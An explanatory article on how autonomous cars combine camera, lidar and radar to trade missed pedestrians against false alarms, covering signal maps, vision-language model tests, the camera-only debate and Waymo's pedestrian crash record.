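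| Rule | Pedestrians missed | False alarms in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 10% | 1% |
| Lidar alone | 15% | 2% |
| Brake if either reports a person | 1.5% | 3% |
| Brake only if both do | 23.5% | 0.02% |

A system that acts when either sensor detects a pedestrian produces more false alarms than either sensor alone, and one that requires both to agree misses more pedestrians. Choosing between these rules trades one error for the other, much like setting a detection threshold.

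Software can reduce both errors by combining the sensors' scores. At a threshold of 0.45, the basic detector from the earlier example misses 6.7% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm for 6.7% of harmless things. If a second sensor gives equally good scores with independent errors, and the software applies the same threshold to the average of the two scores, both figures fall to 1.7%. A score far from the threshold can then outweigh one close to it, so designers don't have to decide in advance which sensor to follow when the two disagree.

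Working systems often keep objects that only one sensor detects. *CLIFE* (2026) describes a system of roadside cameras and lidar that detects pedestrians and cyclists. When only one sensor detects something, the system keeps it as a possible object to avoid missing people when the other sensor drops out.

*Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) tested a tracker that could continue with one sensor when the other failed. In two tests, its miss rates were about 0.25% and 0.30%. The drawback of this approach was its higher false-positive rates, about 4.20% and 4.45%. The paper attributes the false positives to mistakes in matching radar objects with camera objects. In one case, a false radar object appeared as a person in the combined output.

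### Do the sensors fail together?

All these gains depend on how independent the errors are, and two sensors on the same roof often have the same blind spots. Suppose parked vans hide 5% of pedestrians from both sensors, and the sensors' total miss rates stay at 10% and 15%. If their other misses are independent, a car that brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian will miss 5.5% of them instead of 1.5%.

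Averaging scores also helps less when errors are related. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sensors' scores, both error rates in the averaging example fall only from 6.7% to 4.2%, and with a correlation of 1 they do not fall.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that errors from different sensors are approximately independent, separately for misses and for ghosts (false detections). Radar works well in bad weather but can respond to irrelevant metal objects, which are unlikely to confuse a camera. Fog, rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but a camera may miss an object, while lidar may detect a ghost in the particles in the air.

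That is a good reason to expect few shared errors in fog, but it does not help the car choose between the sensors when they disagree. If the lidar detects something and the camera does not, it may be a person the camera cannot see or a patch of fog. Braking for every lidar detection would cause false alarms, and braking only when the camera also detects something would cause misses.

Some faults affect the data before the software combines it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives frozen images and delays as examples. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 2.8 metres during a lidar delay of 0.2 seconds. The software may then fail to match a pedestrian in the lidar data with the same pedestrian in the camera image, even though both sensors detected her. According to the paper, a disturbance outside the car can also combine with a worn or misaligned sensor to produce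 errors that look like ordinary clutter.

Running several neural networks on the same images is a cheaper kind of redundancy, but the networks tend to make the same mistakes. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) tested groups of up to five networks, retrained to make their errors more independent, and they still performed far worse than expected of independent networks. The tests used simple classification problems, so the shortfall may be larger or smaller on the road.

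### Maps that show where to expect a signal

A signal map stores the position of each traffic light and the lanes it controls. The car estimates its own position and calculates where each light should appear in the image. For the example camera, a light 33 metres ahead and 4 metres above the camera should appear 242 pixels above the horizon. A 30-centimetre error in the car's estimated sideways position would shift the calculated point by 18 pixels, so the software searches a small window around it.

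On a stretch of highway with no mapped signal, there is no window, so the software can reject the moon even if it looks like an amber light. If the moon appears behind a real junction, it may start inside the window. But the window moves up the image as the car approaches the junction, while the moon stays in place. At 25 metres per second, a window that extends 30 pixels above and below the expected point no longer contains the moon after about 0.15 seconds.

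The map can also prevent misses. Without it, the software can't distinguish an undetected red light from no light at all. If the map shows a light there, the car can slow down until the software detects it, but the car will also slow unnecessarily when a tall lorry is blocking the view of a green light.

Roadworks are a harder problem because temporary signals are not on the map, so software that trusts only the map will drive through their red lights. If a road authority moves a signal 3 metres sideways, then from 33 metres away it appears about 180 pixels from its expected position, well outside the window. A car that waits for the old signal may stop unnecessarily, and if it also ignores the new one, it may later set off on red.

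A designer can reduce these errors by requiring stronger evidence for unmapped signals, such as a higher score and movement through the image that fits a nearby object. The movement test would rule out the moon but not a temporary signal. But the car would still recognise temporary signals later than permanent ones.

Researchers had described signal maps by 2011, and companies still build driverless services around detailed maps. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported in 2021 that Waymo and Cruise drove only on streets mapped with high-resolution laser scans. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars still drive only on pre-mapped roads. Tesla appears to use some map data too, since NHTSA asked whether its cars' reading of red lights had conflicted with a map.

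Maps can show where people are likely to cross, but not where a pedestrian is. Relying too heavily on likely crossing places causes misses. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software did not by default expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk.

### Longer video and end-to-end networks

A model that uses several seconds of video can keep track of a child who has walked behind a parked van and slow the car before the child reappears. It can also tell a traffic signal from the moon by how the light moves through the image. But if the child turns back while hidden behind the van, the model may brake for someone who is no longer there. Using a shorter stretch of video reduces these false alarms, but the model then loses track of more hidden people.

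Training one network to drive from camera images removes some errors that arise between separate steps. Nobody has to choose a threshold that discards a faint pedestrian before any information about her reaches the planning software. The network can also learn to drive over shadows if the drivers in its training data did so. But it gets little practice with rare events, such as a person lying in the road, and it may copy drivers who fail to yield.

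Missed pedestrians and false detections are harder to count when a model can plan the car's path without relying on a list of detected objects. Testers have to judge the driving itself by staging scenes with and without a person and recording whether the car slows.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. Its training data covers far more than driving scenes, so it might recognise that the traffic lights on a lorry are cargo. In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) tested how well three such models list what is on the road. They gave the models 1,000 daytime front-camera images taken in Boston, from the nuScenes dataset, and asked for vehicles, pedestrians on the road, and traffic lights with their colours.

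| Model | Real objects missed | Objects invented | Images with a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 2,862 | 1,418 | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2,123 | 154 | 22.9% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 1,591 | 252 | 28.7% |

All three models missed more objects than they falsely detected. The newer GPT-4.5-preview missed 25% fewer objects than GPT-4o but falsely detected 64% more, though it made fewer errors in total. The scoring formula counts a red light reported as green as both a missed red light and a false detection of a green one. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones may do better.

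Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also tried a check that doesn't need the right answer. LLaVA described each image five times, and GPT-4o judged whether the other four answers supported the first. The check approved only 62 of 1,000 answers, 57 of them correct, and rejected another 633 correct answers. As with sensors, requiring agreement removed most false reports but also many true ones. The paper's definition of "correct" must be looser here, since LLaVA's lists were perfect for only 7.8% of the images.

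Slow responses are another obstacle. In a small sample, the models took an average of six seconds to respond, and a car at 30 km/h travels 50 metres in that time. Faster hardware or smaller models could shorten the delay.

Smaller models can have strong biases that an overall score hides. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open models with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. On the questions about bad weather, PaliGemma and SmolVLM were both right 66.7% of the time. PaliGemma did about equally well whether the right answer was yes or no. SmolVLM was right 85.8% of the time when the answer was no but only 43.8% when it was yes, so it would often deny that there was a hazard.

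Moondream had the opposite bias, toward answering yes. It was right on 76.0% of the questions whose correct answer was yes and 46.5% of those whose correct answer was no. Its accuracy was 80.2% at night but 36.6%, below chance, in clear daytime scenes. Not every question was about a hazard, so these figures are not miss and false-alarm rates, but a model that usually answers yes will tend to warn of hazards that are not there.

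The models also kept giving confident driving decisions when Gangisetty and colleagues replaced the image with a blank one. They must have based those answers on the wording of the question and what they had learned about driving in general. In a car, such a model could give a sensible warning about pedestrians without having detected any.

### The case for cameras alone

Cost is the simplest argument for a camera-only car. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* points out that Americans take more than 3.6 billion ride-hailing trips a year, so a mature robotaxi service would need millions of vehicles, and cameras are cheaper than lidar. A cheap system could also prevent more crashes in total than a better one that few people can afford, although the lower cost does not make any single car safer.

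Elon Musk goes further and claims that extra sensors reduce safety. In a 2025 post quoted by Electrek, he asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety, and that this ambiguity was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Futurism replied that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel.

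Musk is right that badly combined sensors can add errors, as the spurious person in the radar tracker shows. But a second type of sensor can also reveal errors. When a camera and a radar disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the software can slow the car while it gathers more evidence. A camera-only car that misses a person gets no such warning.

Tesla's record gives some support to both sides. Electrek writes that Tesla engineers reportedly tried to persuade Musk to keep radar, and complaints of phantom braking rose after the company began removing it. Tesla has since claimed that a breakthrough, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA noted the claim in March 2026 but did not confirm it.

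Two tests favour camera-only cars. In the IIHS night trials, the Subaru with two cameras far outperformed two cars that combined a camera with radar. In Dongchedi's 2025 tests in China, Tesla's Model 3 and Model X each passed five of six motorway scenarios, the best result among 36 models, according to Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025). Many Chinese manufacturers use lidar as well as cameras. The Denza Z9GT and Aito M9 each failed three scenarios, and the Xiaomi SU7 passed only one.

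Six scenarios are too few for a precise ranking. If every car had an even chance of passing each one, about four of the 36 would pass at least five by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for both Teslas' results, since two particular cars would both do this only about 1% of the time. Tesla's software probably handled these scenarios well. But the Chinese cars also had different software and training data, so their results do not show that lidar made them worse.

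Euro NCAP's test of the Volvo EX90, a large electric SUV, is even less informative about lidar. The European safety-rating programme for new cars found that the EX90 scored much like the Polestar 3, which it had tested without lidar. The EX90 earned 92% for protecting adult occupants, 93% for child occupants and 86% for its driver-assistance technology. Most of the occupant scores depend on how the car protects people in a crash, and Euro NCAP says the EX90's lidar played no part in the performance it assessed. The similar scores therefore cannot show whether a working lidar would help.

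### Waymo's record with pedestrians

The largest body of evidence on cars with additional sensors comes from Waymo, whose fleet combines cameras, radar and lidar. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports seven crashes that involved a pedestrian and injured someone, compared with 93 expected from human drivers in the same areas. That is about 0.03 per million miles instead of 0.34, a reduction of 93%. Because seven is a small count, the estimate is uncertain, but the true reduction is probably between 84% and 97%.

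The expected figure includes an adjustment for the about 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without it, the expected figure for human drivers would be about 63 crashes and the reduction would be 89%, so the adjustment does not explain the result. The comparison excludes freeways and covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones.

Quartz describes Waymo's research as peer-reviewed, but the latest peer-reviewed paper on the company's list covers a much shorter distance than the later figures, which use the same methods. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, and found a statistically significant reduction in pedestrian crashes with injuries. The paper comes from Waymo's own safety research, and the company supplied the mileage.

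An independent analysis points the same way but has too few crashes to be sure. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint that has not yet completed peer review, examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police. One involved a pedestrian, a rate 76% lower than that of human drivers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 97% lower to 69% higher. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about four pedestrian crashes on average, with about an 8% chance of having one or none.

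Teoh and colleagues also provide a rough check on dangerous false braking. If Waymo's cars often braked hard for no reason, other drivers should hit them from behind more often. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 40% lower than that of human drivers, although this difference was also just short of statistical significance. The figure does not count needless stops that ended without a crash.

### Why none of these results isolates the sensors

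Waymo's results come from comparing a complete driverless service with human drivers, not with the same cars without lidar. Its low injury rate could come from the extra sensors, detailed maps, remote assistance, cautious driving or the absence of drunk drivers. Tesla's Full Self-Driving requires a supervising driver, who may prevent crashes the software would have caused, so comparing the two fleets' crashes per mile would not isolate the effect of the sensors either.

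The track tests also don't isolate the effect of sensors. The Subaru differed from the other cars in its software as well as its sensors, and its pair of cameras can estimate distance by comparing two views. Dongchedi's cars differed in much more than whether they had lidar. A car with fewer sensors can outperform one with more if its software is better.

To isolate the effect of lidar, a company could record drives with all its sensors, then train two versions of its software, one with the lidar data and one without. It would have to tune both versions to the same false-alarm rate before comparing how many pedestrians they missed. The recordings would need to include enough darkness, glare and fog, because the sensors are most likely to disagree in those conditions.
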